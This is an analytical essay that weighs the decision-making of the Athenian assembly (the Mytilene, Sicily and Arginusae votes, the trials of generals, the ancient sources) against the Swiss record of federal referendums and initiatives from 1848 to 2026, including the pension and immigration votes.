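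The jurors gave no reasons for their verdicts, so nobody can tell whether they struck down a decree because it was illegal or because its proposer was unpopular. Earlier verdicts could persuade them but not bind them. The jurors checked decrees against higher law, which is the core of judicial review, but the suit lacked the independent judges and written reasons that make a modern court's rulings fairly predictable.

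### Clauses against change

The Athenians also tried to make some decisions permanent by including in them a penalty for anyone who proposed a change. Modern states usually reserve this kind of protection for basic rights. Schwartzberg argues that the Athenians used it mainly to reassure their allies, who had reason to worry that the assembly could reverse a decision at its next meeting. She also notes that decrees awarding honours had no penalty clauses, and suggests that Athens wanted to be able to withdraw an honour if the recipient later harmed the city.

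In 377 BC the Athenians passed a decree inviting other Greek states to join a new league against Sparta. It ordered the destruction of any inscriptions in Athens unfavourable to the cities that joined. Anyone who proposed to undo its terms was to lose his political rights and property and be tried for breaking up the alliance.

An earlier clause shows how little protection this gave when most voters wanted a change. In 431 BC, according to Thucydides, the Athenians set aside a reserve of a thousand talents and made it punishable by death to propose spending it on anything except defending the city against an attack by sea. In 412 BC, when the important allied island of Chios revolted after the Athenian defeat in Sicily, they lifted the penalty and voted to use the money. The reserve had lasted nineteen years by then, but the clause added only one step to the decision to spend it.

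## Whether the three decisions were typical of Athens

The votes on Mytilene, Sicily and the Arginusae generals are famous because each ended in disaster or nearly did. Cases chosen for that reason cannot show how often the assembly decided badly. Judging that would require knowing how many decisions it made and how the others turned out.

### How many decrees the assembly passed

If the Assembly met forty times a year and passed nine decrees at each meeting, it passed 360 a year, or about 29,000 between 403 and 322 BC, which is close to Hansen's estimate of 30,000. Lambert (2016), in *The Selective Inscribing of Laws and Decrees in Late Classical Athens*, counts about 550 decrees surviving on stone from those years. His figures imply that ancient writers mention about 200 more, so historians know something about roughly one decree in forty.

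The three famous votes fall between 427 and 406 BC, a period for which the number of meetings is less certain. At the later rate, the assembly would have passed about 7,900 decrees in those twenty-two years, and the three would be one in 2,600. If it met only ten times a year, they would be one in 660. Both figures are too favorable to the assembly, because most decrees did not put lives or the city's safety at risk. If one in fifty did, to use an invented figure, there would have been about 160 such decisions at the higher rate, and three bad ones would be about 2% of them.

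There were also more than three such decisions. The Athenians killed the men of Scione and Melos. In 430 BC, according to Thucydides, they caught some Peloponnesian envoys on their way to Persia and killed them the same day, without a trial or a chance to speak. They called this retaliation, because the Spartans had been killing traders they captured at sea.

The assembly could also be patient. Herodotus reports that in the 480s BC the Athenians were about to share out the profits of their silver mines, ten drachmas to each man. Themistocles persuaded them to build warships instead, and in 480 BC those ships helped defeat the Persians at Salamis.

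### The witnesses and the inscriptions

Thucydides lost his command and was exiled after he arrived too late to save Amphipolis, a valuable northern city, from the Spartans. A late ancient biography names Cleon as his accuser, which would explain some of his dislike of the man. Xenophon left Athens in 401 BC to fight for a Persian prince, later served under a Spartan king, and lived in exile on an estate the Spartans gave him. Plato was related to Critias, a leader of the Thirty, and a democratic jury had sentenced his teacher Socrates to death.

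Thucydides, Xenophon and Plato all had reason to think badly of the democracy, so what they concede in its favour deserves particular weight. Thucydides marvels at how long Athens held out after the Sicilian disaster, when most of its allies had revolted and Persia was paying for the enemy's fleet. Xenophon writes that the democrats kept the oaths of the amnesty of 403 BC. A letter attributed to Plato says that the Thirty soon made the previous government look like gold. Gowder cites another hostile writer, an anonymous aristocrat, who admitted that very few Athenians had lost their civic rights unjustly.

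Inscriptions come from the city rather than its critics, but they have their own bias. Lambert compared the laws and decrees inscribed between 352 and 322 BC with those Demosthenes is known to have proposed, nearly all of which come from literary texts.

| Subject | Inscribed on stone | Proposed by Demosthenes |
|---|---|---|
| Honours | 180 (87%) | 11 (26%) |
| Religion | 9 (4%) | 1 (2%) |
| Treaties and other foreign policy | 13 (6%) | 3 (7%) |
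| Other | 4 (2%) | 28 (65%) |

The last row includes military orders, embassies, arrests and a death sentence. Lambert argues that the Athenians rarely carved such decrees because they inscribed what they meant to last, such as a privilege or a treaty. When they declared war on Philip of Macedon, they voted to destroy the stone that recorded their peace with him. They did carve the decrees for the Sicilian expedition, but they probably would never have carved an order like the one to kill the Mytilenians.

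Liddel writes in *Decrees of Fourth-Century Athens (403/2-322/1 BC)* that inscriptions present a decree as the uncontroversial decision of the whole people, while literary authors often describe it as the work of a self-interested politician. The inscriptions therefore make the assembly look calmer than it was, and the historians and orators probably make it look more quarrelsome. The inscriptions prove that the assembly handled a great deal of ordinary business, but they cannot show how often its decisions on war and punishment failed.

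### How often generals stood trial

The treatment of generals is a better test, because the Athenians elected ten every year and ancient writers took an interest in their trials. *So Mischievous a Beaste* (1985), an article on how the Athenians treated their politicians, cites Hansen's count for 432 to 355 BC. There were 770 one-year generalships in that period, and historians know who held about 300 of them. Of the 160 men who held those 300, 33 faced impeachment, a prosecution for grave offences such as treason.

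About one known general in five was impeached at some point in his career. Measured by years of service, the rate is 11% of the known terms but 4% of all 770 terms. The 11% figure may be too high, because generals who were tried were more likely to be recorded. The 4% figure assumes that none of the generals whose names are lost were impeached. Both figures leave out other kinds of prosecution.

Historians also disagree about which trials were impeachments. In *How to Impeach in Classical Athens*, Kucharski (2026) explains that Hansen identified about 130 cases, against generals and others, but that a recent theory by Harris would leave only seventeen reliable ones. Harris thinks that a prosecutor began an impeachment by filing a written charge with officials, so he classifies many trials that began in the assembly as something else. Kucharski defends the older view by citing a speech by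 Hyperides, in which the defendant says that his accusers first made their charges in the assembly when they submitted the impeachment. The dispute is mainly about what to call the procedure, since many of the generals still stood trial even if Harris is right.

Death sentences are a poor guide to how many men Athens executed. *Voluntary Exile and Eisangelia in Athens* (Loddo 2019) shows that many defendants fled before their trials and that the courts condemned them in their absence. Athens prosecuted four ambassadors in 392 BC. Demosthenes says the penalty was death, while the historian Philochorus says it was exile. Hansen thought the courts changed such death sentences to exile, but Loddo argues that the men remained outlaws whom the Athenians could pursue abroad.

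Most other officials seem to have had much less to fear. Hansen (1983) notes in *Rhetores and Strategoi in Fourth-Century Athens* that more than 1,200 officials had to submit accounts of their conduct every year. Sources covering more than a century mention only about ten public prosecutions that resulted. There must have been more, but ancient writers evidently found the trials of minor officials too uninteresting to record.

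Harris, in *The Rule of Law and Military Organisation in the Greek Polis*, argues that the Athenians' fear of tyranny made them worse at war, because it led them to divide commands among several generals and let politicians attack those generals afterwards. Besides the Arginusae trial, he cites a sea battle at Embata in the 350s BC, during a revolt of Athens' allies. The general Chares attacked although his colleagues Timotheus and Iphicrates thought it too risky. After losing, he accused them of treason, and a court convicted Timotheus. Hamel (1998), in *Athenian Generals*, likewise holds that the people kept control of their commanders partly through "a climate of fear".

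Morassi (2022), in *War Mandates in the Peloponnesian War*, thinks that the generals had more freedom than this suggests. Fewer than a quarter of the orders Hamel collected specify how a general should conduct his campaign, and most give only a region, an enemy or an aim. Alcibiades is the only general the assembly is known to have recalled in the fifth century. But generals who were free to run their own campaigns could still fear a trial at home, as Nicias did when he refused to leave Syracuse. The evidence that the Athenians were harsh to generals is stronger than the evidence that they constantly interfered with them.

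The assembly eventually stopped trying such cases. Scafuro, in *Law and Politics in the Fourth Century*, finds twelve impeachments between the start of the century and 362 BC for which the place of the final hearing is known. The assembly heard eight of them, all against generals. Courts, where juries voted by secret ballot, heard all 27 of the later ones. Hansen suggested that the Athenians made the change to save money, since a jury cost less than an assembly, and to moderate the democracy.

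### Madison, Grote, Finley and Ober

In 1788 James Madison used Athens as a warning in *Federalist* 55, one of a series of essays urging Americans to ratify the United States constitution he had helped to write. Critics complained that a House of Representatives with 65 members would be too small. Madison answered that passion always defeats reason in a very large assembly. Even if every citizen had been a Socrates, he wrote, "every Athenian assembly would still have been a mob".

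The Arginusae trial supports Madison, since the crowd there frightened men who knew the law into dropping their objections. So does the case of the elderly general Phocion in 318 BC. According to Plutarch, the assembly shouted him down when he tried to defend himself, condemned him by a show of hands, and later put up a statue to him. But if size alone had made the assembly a mob, it could hardly have listened to Diodotus and spared most of the Mytilenians.

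In *Federalist* 63 Madison argued for a senate that could hold back a rash measure until the people had calmed down. He thought such a senate would have saved the Athenians from sentencing a man to drink hemlock one day and voting him statues the next. Readers often take this as a reference to Socrates, but a jury condemned him, so his case is evidence against the courts rather than the assembly.

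The Athenians' overnight change of mind about Mytilene is good evidence for Madison's point about delay. It is less certain that his remedy, a senate, would have worked, because Athens already had a smaller body, the Council of 500, which had time to reflect in 406 BC and still backed Callixenus' motion. Madison could have replied that 500 men chosen by lot for a year were nothing like a small senate with long terms.

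George Grote, an English banker and former member of parliament, wrote the most influential defence of Athens in his *History of Greece* (1846–56). He compared demagogues such as Cleon to opposition speakers in a modern parliament, who exposed the failures of men in office, and he thought Thucydides had treated Cleon unfairly. His best example was the Sicilian expedition, in which he faulted the Athenians for trusting Nicias too much. Nicias was rich, pious and respectable, the kind of leader whom critics of the democracy usually wanted the people to follow. Grote is convincing about the conduct of the campaign but less so about the decision to launch it, since Nicias had argued against going and the voters had followed Alcibiades.

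The historian Moses Finley argued in *Athenian Demagogues* (1962) that Athenian democracy could not have worked without demagogues. Athens had no political parties and no cabinet with a programme, and attendance at the assembly changed from one meeting to the next. Somebody therefore had to study the finances, the food supply and the enemy's strength, and then persuade several thousand people to act. A leader had no term of office to protect him, so he had to persuade the assembly again and again. Finley considered Pericles a demagogue in the same sense as Cleon, and thought historians should judge both by their results rather than their manners.

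This is a serious objection to Thucydides, who held that Pericles led the people while his successors gave in to their whims. It explains why Athens always had demagogues and means their presence was not a sign of decay. But it does not show that their advice was usually good, and a system that depended so heavily on persuasive speakers was very vulnerable when the most persuasive one was wrong.

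Josiah Ober, in *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008), tried to measure how well the city did overall. He compared Athens with other Greek states on measures such as public buildings, the spread of their coins and how often Greek authors mentioned each state, and Athens came out ahead. He attributed this to institutions that brought scattered knowledge together. Each year, for example, the Council of 500 made farmers, traders and craftsmen from across the territory work side by side, and they learned whom to ask about ships, silver or grain.

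Athens also had rich silver mines, a large population and, for part of the period, an empire that paid tribute. Ober's best answer is that the city prospered again in the fourth century without the empire. His argument fits routine administration better than sudden decisions about war. In 415 BC, what some voters knew about Sicily was of little use if those with doubts were afraid to speak.

### Rule by the few

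Small governing groups in Greece also killed prisoners and their own citizens. In 427 BC, the summer of the Mytilene debate, the town of Plataea surrendered to Sparta after a long siege. Thucydides says that five Spartan judges asked each prisoner whether he had done anything in the war to help Sparta and its allies. The prisoners asked to make a longer defence. The judges heard it, then asked each man the same question again and had him killed when he could not say yes. The Spartans killed at least 200 Plataeans and 25 Athenians and enslaved the women.

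The Spartans had plenty of time to think, and Thucydides believed that they acted mainly to please the Thebans, whose help they needed. By his figures, the Athenians killed more people after the revolt of Mytilene than the Spartans did at Plataea. But the Athenians at least held a second vote on Mytilene, and nobody in Sparta is known to have asked for one on the Plataeans.

Spartans could be angry with their commanders too. In 418 BC, after King Agis let an enemy army escape, the Spartans came close to pulling down his house and fining him 100,000 drachmas. Agis talked them out of it, and they gave him ten advisers instead.

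The oligarchs known as the Thirty killed at least 1,500 people in Athens in 404 and 403 BC, according to the *Constitution of Athens*. Some were resident foreigners whose property the Thirty wanted. If most were citizens, then by Gowder's figure of 30,000 citizens, the Thirty killed nearly one in twenty in less than a year. In Xenophon's account, a democrat says the Thirty killed almost as many Athenians in eight months as the Peloponnesians had in ten years of war.

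The democrats had good reason to take revenge when they returned. *The Universe of Transitional Justice* (Elster 2004) describes how they changed the constitution but put reconciliation ahead of punishing the oligarchs. Gowder notes that they enforced the amnesty so strictly that the Council executed a man without trial for seeking vengeance. The execution was illegal, but it helped to prevent a cycle of killings.

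The Thirty are an extreme case because they came to power after Athens was defeated and relied on Spartan troops. Sparta is a better example for admirers of oligarchy. Thucydides wrote that it had kept the same constitution for more than four hundred years, far longer than the Athenian democracy lasted.

### How long the democracy lasted

Historians usually date the start of the democracy to the reforms of Cleisthenes in 508 BC, which means it lasted about 186 years. Gowder begins his account in about 462 BC, when a council of former magistrates lost most of its powers. Counted from then, the democracy lasted about 140 years. The oligarchic governments of 411 and 404 BC interrupted it for about two years in all. After the second restoration, it lasted another 81 years, and the reforms that came with the restoration may have helped it last.

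A foreign army ended the democracy after the assembly had voted for war. Alexander the Great had ordered the Greek cities to take back their exiles, so Athens would have had to give up the island of Samos, where many Athenians had settled. When he died in 323 BC, the Athenians led a revolt against Macedon. Diodorus says that the men of property wanted peace but the majority overruled them. The Macedonians won at sea and on land the following year. Their commander Antipater put a garrison in the harbour district and limited political rights to men who had property worth at least 2,000 drachmas. According to Plutarch, more than 12,000 Athenians lost their vote.

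## The Swiss federal record from 1848 to 2026

Historians have the result of every Swiss federal vote since 1848, whereas they know something about roughly one Athenian decree in forty. The Swiss government's *Popular votes* counted 330 voting days by the spring of 2026, and three more took place by 29 November. On those 333 days the Swiss decided about 690 proposals.

### How often voters said yes

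| Type of vote | Votes held | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory referendum | 228 | About 170 | 75% |
| Optional referendum | 219 | 128 | 58% |
| Popular initiative | 245 | 27 | 11% |

The referendum figures come from *Politics* (2024), a summary by the Federal Statistical Office (FSO), and the initiative figures come from *Der Bund kurz erklärt* (2026), the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei)'s yearly guide to the state. All three rows also include the votes held since those publications.

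Voters have accepted three quarters of the proposals that parliament was obliged to put to them and rejected nearly nine in ten citizens' initiatives. Optional referendums are held only on laws that opponents have collected 50,000 signatures against, so the 58% acceptance rate understates how acceptable parliament's laws are in general. The 11% acceptance rate for initiatives also comes from a biased sample, because committees often withdraw an initiative once parliament has offered them part of what they wanted.

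Half of all votes up to March 2024 took place in the previous 39 years, and only 8% in the nineteenth century. Initiatives account for much of the increase. *Switzerland's referendum habit* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted by Swissinfo, reports fewer than one initiative a year until 1970 and more than four a year in this century. Fifteen of the 27 successful initiatives date from after 2000. The double majority rule has blocked only two initiatives that won most voters, in 1955 and 2020, because they did not also win most cantons.

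Turnout averaged 49.7% in the five years to March 2024, above the long-run figure of a little over 40%. It varies widely with the subject. An environmental initiative in February 2025 drew 38% of voters, while four subjects in March 2026, including the funding of public broadcasting, drew more than 55%. The highest turnout since women gained the federal vote in 1971 was 78.7%, in December 1992, when 50.3% of voters and most cantons rejected membership of the European Economic Area, the European Union's extended single market.

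### One initiative from signatures to law

In 2020 the Swiss trade union federation launched an initiative for a thirteenth monthly state pension payment each year. Its progress can be compared with the time limits in *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025), a factsheet by parliament's staff, the Parlamentsdienste.

| Stage | Legal limit | Pension initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting signatures | 18 months | March 2020 to May 2021 |
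| Government's report to parliament | 12 months after submission, or 18 with a counter-proposal | May 2022 |
| Parliament's recommendation | 30 months after submission, or up to 42 with a counter-proposal | March 2023 |
| Popular vote | 10 months after that, or up to 16 in an election year | March 2024 |
| Implementing law | No general limit | Passed in 2025; first payment in December 2026 |

The pension initiative came to a vote after four years, and pensioners began to benefit after almost seven. An initiative that uses the full normal time at every stage comes to a vote 58 months after its launch, and a counter-proposal and an election could extend this to 76 months. By comparison, the Athenians held their two votes on Sicily five days apart.

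The signature requirement is easier to meet than it used to be. The threshold of 100,000 dates from 1977, when the population was about two thirds of its present size, and now amounts to 1.8% of the 5.6 million people entitled to vote. Committees can also pay firms to collect signatures. A retired politician told the Financial Times of a saying that a million francs buys 100,000 of them. Police searched several collecting firms in January 2026, and the authorities have found forged signatures in several cases. The requirement mostly stops committees that have neither members nor money, regardless of how good their ideas are.

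Parliament's check on validity stops almost nothing. By March 2025 it had declared four initiatives wholly invalid and one partly so.

Counter-proposals matter much more. According to the factsheet's tables, parliament finished its work on 98 initiatives between 2007 and 2023. Committees withdrew 28 of them, and voters rejected 59 and accepted 11. Committees withdrew 20 of the 37 initiatives for which parliament had adopted a counter-proposal, but only 8 of the other 61. Parliament probably makes offers mainly to committees that might win or might settle, so the offer itself does not explain the whole difference. But many committees clearly preferred securing part of their demand to risking a vote on all of it.

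Voters sometimes choose parliament's counter-proposal over the initiative that prompted it. In March 2026 they rejected an initiative to protect cash and accepted parliament's milder text with 73.4% in favour. gfs.bern's post-vote survey, *Mobilising support for the SRG initiative and individual taxation*, found that most respondents agreed there was a problem and thought the counter-proposal was the more proportionate answer.

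Early support for an initiative also erodes in the months before a vote. An initiative to ban the sale and use of noisy fireworks had about 80% support in early surveys. According to Le News' *Swiss voters to decide on fireworks ban* (2026), Parliament considered banning only firecrackers, but the two chambers could not agree, and the committee had called the idea inadequate. On 29 November 2026 the initiative passed with 59.8% of the vote and a majority in every canton. Most initiatives start with less than 80% support, and a fall of twenty points would defeat them.

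Even then, parliament still has to write the law that carries out the change. The fireworks text allows large organised displays and quieter fireworks, so members of parliament must decide what counts as noisy. They can soften a result at this stage, as they did after the 2014 immigration vote.

A failed initiative can still have consequences. In November 2025, 78.3% of voters rejected a 50% tax on very large inheritances, but according to the Financial Times, the referendum prompted many wealthy people to leave the country.

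### The threat of a referendum

Citizens rarely use the optional referendum, but the political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in *Plebiszit und pluralitäre Demokratie* (1970) that it had transformed Swiss lawmaking. Parliament and government cannot know which laws will be challenged, so they consult the cantons, the parties and the large associations while a law is still a draft, and give way to any group that could collect the signatures and win the vote. As a result, a law's likely opponents have often helped to write it before it is published.

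Voters rejected 42% of the laws that went to an optional referendum, which gives a parliamentary majority an incentive to compromise. Suppose the majority values its preferred law at 100 and expects a challenge with the average chance of success. The law's expected value is then 58, so the majority should accept any compromise worth more than 58 that prevents the challenge, even one that gives up a third of what it wanted.

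The early history fits this account. After 1874, Catholic conservatives, who had lost the civil war of 1847, repeatedly used the new referendum to defeat laws passed by the ruling liberals. In 1891 the liberals gave them a seat in the Federal Council. Athens had also used a threat to deter bad proposals, but there the proposer risked a ruinous fine. A Swiss politician whose law is defeated in a referendum faces no such penalty, and so can more easily try again with a better one.

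The Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024) shows how seldom the threat is carried out.

| Parliament | Acts open to optional referendum | Put to a vote | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | 241 | 7 (2.9%) | 3 |
| 2011–2015 | 247 | 12 (4.9%) | 2 |
| 2015–2019 | 204 | 12 (5.9%) | 5 |
| 2019–2023 | 244 | 21 (8.6%) | 8 |

Over the sixteen years, opponents forced a vote on 52 of 936 acts, or 5.6%, which is close to the 6% for the twentieth century. Voters rejected 18, or 1.9% of all acts.

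Neidhart's thesis predicts a low rate of challenge, but a low rate does not prove the thesis. Many laws are technical, and few people would collect signatures against them even if parliament had consulted nobody. The co-option of the conservatives and the habit of consulting opponents early are better evidence. The rate tripled between the first of these parliaments and the last. Three of the 21 votes in the last period concerned urgent laws already in force, but without them the rate would still be 8%. Either compromise has become harder, or parties have found referendum campaigns more useful.

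The bargaining also favours organised groups. The Bundeskanzlei says lawmakers take account of groups capable of forcing a referendum. A trade union or a farmers' association can make that threat, while groups with few members and little money cannot.

### Spending in the cantons and the debt brake

Critics of popular government have long expected voters to spend freely and refuse to pay. The Swiss cantons are a good place to test this, since they share a currency, national government and foreign policy but have different voting rules. Only some cantons require a popular vote on every new project above a certain cost.

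In *Budget Referendums and Government Spending* (2003), Lars Feld and John Matsusaka compared the cantons' spending from 1980 to 1998. After allowing for differences such as income and population, they estimated that a mandatory vote on new spending lowered a canton's total spending by about 19%.

Thrifty people may choose both low spending and strict voting rules, so the rules may not be what keeps spending low. Patricia Funk and Christina Gathmann addressed this objection in *Does Direct Democracy Reduce the Size of Government?* (2011), using data for all cantons from 1890 to 2000. Many cantons changed their rules during that period, so the two economists could compare each canton with itself before and after. They also used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of the rules from whatever had led a canton to adopt them. Their main estimates of the saving range from 13% to 19%,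 with the earlier figure at the top of that range. In a later article, they used each canton's results in federal votes to measure how its citizens felt about public money. Cantons with more direct democracy did have thriftier citizens, and allowing for this reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

These studies measure only amounts of money, so they don't show whether the cancelled projects were wasteful. They are still fairly strong evidence against the idea that voters with a direct say over the budget will exhaust public funds.

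Voters also accepted a limit on federal spending. On 2 December 2001, 84.7% approved the debt brake, a constitutional rule that parliament had drafted after a decade of deficits. It sets a ceiling on each year's spending:

ceiling = expected revenue × (normal output ÷ actual output)

If revenue is 80 billion francs and the economy is producing 2% less than normal, the ceiling is 80 ÷ 0.98, or about 81.6 billion, so the government may run a deficit of about 1.6 billion. In a boom, the ceiling falls below revenue and the government must run a surplus. Parliament can raise the ceiling for exceptional events, but it must offset the extra spending later. The federal debt fell from about 124 billion francs in 2003, when the rule took effect, to about 97 billion in 2019. Steady growth accounts for part of the fall.

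### The extra pension and the tax to pay for it

The debt brake covers the federal budget, while the state pension has its own fund. On 3 March 2024 voters accepted the thirteenth pension payment with 58.2%, against the advice of government and parliament. The political scientist Georg Lutz told the Financial Times that a warning from the main business lobby would once have been enough to defeat such an initiative, but that trust in business had declined.

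The committee did not have to say where the money would come from. Journal21's *Bundesrat und Parlament* (2026) reports that the unions and the Social Democrats had claimed that the pension fund could manage without extra revenue. The payment will cost almost 4.3 billion francs in its first year and more than five billion by 2035. The federal budget automatically covers about a fifth of the first-year cost, and the other 3.4 billion must come from the pension fund.

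After long negotiations, parliament proposed raising value-added tax from 8.1% to 8.5%, which would have brought in about 1.4 billion francs a year, a third of the cost. The unions and the Social Democrats now called the tax necessary to keep pensions secure. On 29 November 2026, 55.2% of voters and 24 of the 26 cantons, all except Basel-Stadt and Neuchâtel, rejected the increase, according to Moneycab's *AHV-Zusatzfinanzierung wird von Volk und Ständen verworfen* (2026). Pensioners were still due to receive their first extra payment the following month.

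Some voters certainly supported the pension payment and opposed the tax to fund it. If the same citizens had voted both times, at least 13% of them must have done so, because the 58.2% who supported the payment and the 55.2% who opposed the tax add up to 13.4 points more than 100%. That minimum is too small to show that the public as a whole wanted the payment without the tax, and even these voters were not necessarily inconsistent. The two main opponents of the tax, the conservative Swiss People's Party and the liberal FDP, did not propose to abolish the payment. The People's Party wanted the government to fund it by cutting other spending. The FDP argued that the tax would hurt households and small firms, and it pressed for structural reform, with a higher retirement age under discussion.

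Voters who wanted one of these alternatives could not choose it on the ballot. They could only reject the tax and hope that parliament would propose something else. In Marti (2026), *Nach Abstimmung*, the political scientist Oliver Strijbis doubts that finding another proposal will be easy, since the winning alliance may soon break up and savings alone will not cover the cost.

The decision shows little sign of impulsiveness, since the pension took four years to reach a vote and nobody of importance has campaigned to repeal it. The charge that its backers misled people is more serious, because they later asked for the tax they had said was unnecessary. But voters had also heard the government's warnings about the cost, so it is hard to show that the claim decided the result. The main weakness was that the Swiss voted on the benefit and the tax on different days, which allowed two majorities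 to make inconsistent decisions.

The vote also shows that a compromise reached in parliament can still fail with voters. Parliament had spent months on a text that most parties could accept, but the two parties that rejected it hold four of the seven seats in the Federal Council. Moneycab quotes the political scientist Lukas Golder as saying that a compromise has to taste good at the ballot box, and this one did not. The pension fund will now shrink faster, but this will take years, so parliament and voters have time to try again.

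### The marriage-tax vote that a court annulled

Some Swiss married couples pay more federal income tax than they would if they were single, because the authorities add their incomes together and tax the total at a higher rate. In February 2016 the Swiss voted on a Christian Democratic initiative to end this. Most cantons accepted it, but 50.8% of voters said no.

The government had told voters that the penalty affected about 80,000 two-income couples. In 2018 it admitted that the true number was about 454,000. In April 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result, the first time it had annulled a federal vote. The mistake could easily have changed the outcome, since fewer than one voter in a hundred would have had to switch sides. But the initiative also defined marriage as a union of a man and a woman, and many opponents rejected it for that reason.

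The Athenians had also voted on false information, about Egesta's money, but they learned the truth only after the fleet had sailed. The Swiss court could still repair the damage after three years because the vote had left the law unchanged. If voters had accepted a measure based on wrong figures and people had since arranged their lives around it, an annulment would have been far more disruptive.

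The repeat vote never took place, because the committee withdrew its initiative in 2020. In March 2026 voters approved a law under which spouses will file separate tax returns. The Centre, the party that succeeded the Christian Democrats, still preferred joint taxation and had launched a new initiative, which would have charged couples the lower of the amounts due under joint and separate taxation. On 29 November 2026, 58.9% of voters rejected it. According to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export* (2026), the result clears the way for separate taxation, which is due to take effect by 2032.

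Voters were consistent in 2026, choosing one system in March and declining to add a competing one in November. But the remedy will have taken up to sixteen years from the flawed vote. The delay kept the Swiss from acting on a mistake, but it also left hundreds of thousands of couples paying a tax that nearly every party wanted to change.

### Other reasons for Swiss stability

The federal state has survived since 1848 and its policies seldom change abruptly. Popular votes may have helped, but Switzerland has other advantages that could produce the same result.

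Wealth is the most obvious of them. Rich countries rarely suffer coups, and people with savings have reason to vote cautiously. Yet Switzerland was much poorer when it adopted the referendum in 1874, and a general strike in 1918 showed that its wealth was unevenly shared. Norway and the Netherlands are also rich and stable but seldom hold national referendums. So a country can be stable with or without frequent national votes.

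Federalism probably matters more. The country has four languages, two old Christian confessions and 26 cantons that run their own schools, hospitals and police. Federal votes therefore do not decide many of the most divisive questions, and a group that loses nationally may still govern its own canton. In 2026 the federation and the richer cantons were to transfer 6.4 billion francs to even out differences between cantons. The double majority also comes from federalism, so the effects of federalism are hard to separate from those of the voting rules.

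Government by several parties is a weaker rival explanation because popular votes helped create it. The referendum brought the Catholic conservatives into the Federal Council. An initiative in 1918 introduced proportional elections, after which no party could control parliament alone. The Social Democrats joined the government in 1943, and since 1959 four parties have shared its seven seats. If Neidhart was right, the parties govern together largely because any large party left out could block their laws.

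Neutrality is the main difficulty in comparing Switzerland with Athens. The European powers recognised Swiss neutrality in 1815, and the country stayed out of both world wars. Its voters have decided on armies, alliances and arms sales, but none of the roughly 690 proposals was to start a war. *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (Le News, 2026) reports that 70.1% rejected a stricter definition of neutrality in September 2026. Two months later, 54.3% agreed to let 36 partner countries buy Swiss weapons even while those countries are fighting, although direct and indirect supplies to Ukraine remain banned. Both choices were cautious and made far from any battlefield. Swiss voters have never had to decide, as Athenians did in 415 BC, whether they or their sons would sail to war with an empire to gain or lose.

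## Swiss votes on immigration from 1970 to 2026

Immigration has brought Swiss campaigns closer to the anger and fear of the Athenian assembly than any other subject. Swissinfo counted 42 popular votes on foreigners between 1970 and 2020. Several initiatives have sought to sharply reduce immigration or the number of foreigners already in the country. Of the four in the table below, voters accepted only the 2014 initiative, and parliament then did not enact most of its demands.

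| Vote | Main demand | Yes | Cantonal votes for and against | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 1970 | Limit foreigners to 10% of the number of Swiss citizens in every canton except Geneva | 46% | 7 to 15 | 74.7% |
| 9 February 2014 | Annual caps and quotas on immigration | 50.3% | 14.5 to 8.5 | 56.6% |
| 27 September 2020 | End free movement with the European Union | 38.3% | 3.5 to 19.5 | 59.5% |
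| 14 June 2026 | Keep the population below ten million until 2050 | 45.2% | 10 to 13 | 58.9% |

The popular vote and turnout for 2014 come from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, and those for 2020 from the Swiss government. The 2026 figures come from gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,305 citizens that the Federal Chancellery paid for. Switzerland had only 22 cantonal votes in 1970 because the canton of Jura did not yet exist.

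### The Schwarzenbach initiative of 1970

Foreigners made up about 5% of the Swiss population in 1945 and more than 15% in 1968, as firms recruited workers from abroad, many of them from Italy. A small Zurich party submitted an initiative in 1965 to cap the share at 10%. The government feared a bitter campaign and social unrest, and in 1968 it persuaded the sponsors to withdraw the initiative, according to Dubach (2010), in *Schwarzenbachs «Überfremdungsinitiative» scheitert nur knapp*. James Schwarzenbach, a member of parliament for National Action, opposed the withdrawal and launched his own initiative.

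James Schwarzenbach's 1970 initiative would have given the cantons four years to cut the number of foreigners to 10% of the number of Swiss citizens, or 25% in Geneva. Seventeen cantons would have had to make cuts, and more than half of their employed foreigners with annual permits would have had to leave. Almost every party, association and church opposed it. The government warned of "economic suicide", closed factories and mass unemployment. Supporters ran a campaign that Dubach calls emotional and at times demagogic, arguing that the government and the elite had failed and that so many foreigners threatened the Swiss character.

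All the voters were men, and turnout was the highest since 1947. The initiative did best in the industrial workers' districts of Zurich and Basel, and worst in Italian-speaking Ticino, where 36% supported it.

The initiative lost but still changed policy. Three months before the vote, the government had imposed a ceiling on foreign workers, so citizens who wanted less immigration could vote no and still feel they would get something. The day after the vote, it stopped admitting seasonal workers for fear of exceeding the new limit. The initiative was far harsher than these measures, yet 46% of voters had supported it. Even if the government's response could be called giving in to agitators, ignoring those voters would probably have led to a stronger initiative soon afterwards.

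Later initiatives of the same kind did worse. In October 1974 about 34% voted for one. In March 1977 another won only 29%, on a turnout of 44.6%, according to the *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 12./13. März 77* by the Schweizerische Gesellschaft für praktische Sozialforschung. The years of argument may have cooled opinion, but a recession had also made the subject less explosive, as Dubach (2010) explains in *Rezession nimmt vierter und fünfter Überfremdungsinitiative die Brisanz*.

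### The "mass immigration" vote of 2014

Since 2002 an agreement on free movement has let EU citizens settle in Switzerland if they have a job, work for themselves or can support themselves. The Swiss People's Party (SVP) launched an initiative in 2011 to replace free movement with annual caps and quotas. The party also used the initiative in that year's parliamentary election campaign (Strasser 2019, *Knappe Mehrheit nimmt Gefährdung der Bilateralen für Einwanderungsbremse in Kauf*). An initiative can therefore be worth launching for a party even if it fails.

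The government recommended voting against the initiative. It told voters that caps would contradict the free movement agreement, and that ending that agreement would endanger the six others in the same package, known as Bilaterals I. No member of parliament outside the SVP's group voted for the initiative, and the business associations and trade unions both campaigned against it. Almost four fifths of the newspaper advertisements opposed it. The SVP's posters showed black boots on a Swiss flag and an apple tree whose roots were strangling the country. The party argued that immigration was overloading housing, jobs and transport.

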